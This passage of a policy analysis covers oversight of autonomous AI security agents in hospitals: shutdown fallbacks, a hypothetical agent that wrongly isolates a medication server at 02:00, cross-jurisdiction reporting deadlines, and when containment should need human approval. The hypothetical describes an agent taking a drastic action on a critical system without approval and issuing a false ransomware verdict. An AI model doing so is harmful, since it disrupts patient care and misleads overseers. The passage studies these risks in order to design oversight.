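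The group was most concerned about shutdown. It found that the Bill would not require operators to have a way to disable an AI system, or a fallback for when they disable it. An operator without a fallback may keep a compromised system running to avoid losing the service. A hospital that relies on a security agent because it has no night analyst would face the same choice if that agent were compromised.

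### A hospital server at 02:00

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Tuesday, an agent mistakes a backup job for ransomware and isolates the server that holds a hospital's medication orders. Nurses switch to paper charts and call the help desk. At 02:30, the analyst on call confirms that the server is offline and, after reading the agent's report, suspects ransomware. At 04:30, the analyst discovers the mistake and reconnects the server.

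The table assumes that the hospital, or the response team responsible for it, becomes aware at 02:30.

| Type of hospital | First report due | Recipient | Is this incident reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital in the EU | Wednesday, 02:30 | National response team or regulator | Yes, if the disruption was severe or could have been |
| English NHS trust, 2018 regulations | Friday, 02:30 | Regulator | Yes, if it significantly affected the service |
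| English NHS trust, under the Bill | Wednesday, 02:30 | Regulator and national response team | Probably, if it could have significantly affected the service |
| Private American hospital, under CIRCIA | Friday, 02:30, if the rule applies | CISA | Probably not |
| American veterans' hospital | Tuesday, 03:30 | CISA | Probably, while staff still suspect an attack |
| American military hospital | Set by military procedures | Its component, which reports to DCDC | Probably, at least as a false alarm |

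The hospital or its parent organisation has to report, even if a vendor's software caused the mistake. A contractor that runs the agent may have duties of its own.

The private American hospital probably has nothing to report, because CIRCIA's definition of an incident covers harm done "without lawful authority" and the hospital authorised its agent to isolate computers. CISA's proposed rule also excluded incidents caused in good faith at the owner's specific request. By 04:30, almost three days before a report would have been due, the hospital knows that there was no attack.

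The veterans' hospital has the opposite problem because its department must report by 03:30, an hour before the analyst discovers the mistake. The first official report will probably repeat the agent's false verdict. CISA moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that agencies could report sooner. That is sensible if CISA treats the first report as provisional, but the department should also send a correction as soon as it has one. Otherwise, CISA could warn other hospitals about an attack that never happened.

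In Europe, the hospital may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, because losing access to medical records can be a personal data breach if it puts patients at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending that deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

None of these rules requires the hospital to report the agent's decision in itself. Under NIS2, the decision should appear as the root cause in the final report, which may arrive more than a month after the incident. If the agent had made the same mistake about a minor server, the hospital would not have had to report it. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, but few have much reason to disclose an embarrassing error that harmed nobody.

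The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including those that seriously harm someone's health. The hospital's agent is probably not high-risk, so its vendor would have no such duty. SecODD's due-care conditions include reporting to a registry within fixed times, but they are only a proposal. A regulator who wanted to know how often security agents isolate healthy hospital servers would therefore have only the cases serious enough to report.

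### Should the law require approval first?

Defenders have a good argument against a law that requires a person to approve every containment. The trial in four American states showed that approval can add hours to a response. If the hospital's alert had been real and the analyst had taken half an hour to respond, the ransomware could have spread from the medication server to the laboratory and the operating theatres. A general law cannot account for how quickly a particular hospital answers its alerts at night.

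To allow for speed, the Department of Defense's weapons directive exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target only objects such as missiles. It would be odd to require stricter approval for isolating a laptop than for firing an interceptor. However, the Patriot incidents involved a defensive system of this kind, so systems that must act quickly still need testing.

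A law could avoid much of the delay by requiring human approval only for a short list of actions, such as wiping a computer or isolating a system that keeps patients alive. Hospitals would need somebody on call who could answer within minutes. Large hospitals could probably arrange this, while small ones might have to share a night analyst. Without someone on call, the rule would leave their most important systems unprotected at night.

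The argument about speed does not apply to reporting, because a report after the event does not delay the agent. Hospitals could tell a regulator each quarter how many isolations their agents carried out, how many were later reversed as mistakes and how long each mistaken isolation lasted. Most of this information is already in their logs. Hospitals may worry that honest figures would lead to fines or bad publicity, and a hospital that checked its agent carefully would seem to have a worse agent than one that never checked. The regulator could reduce both problems by publishing only combined figures and by asking how many isolations each hospital had reviewed.
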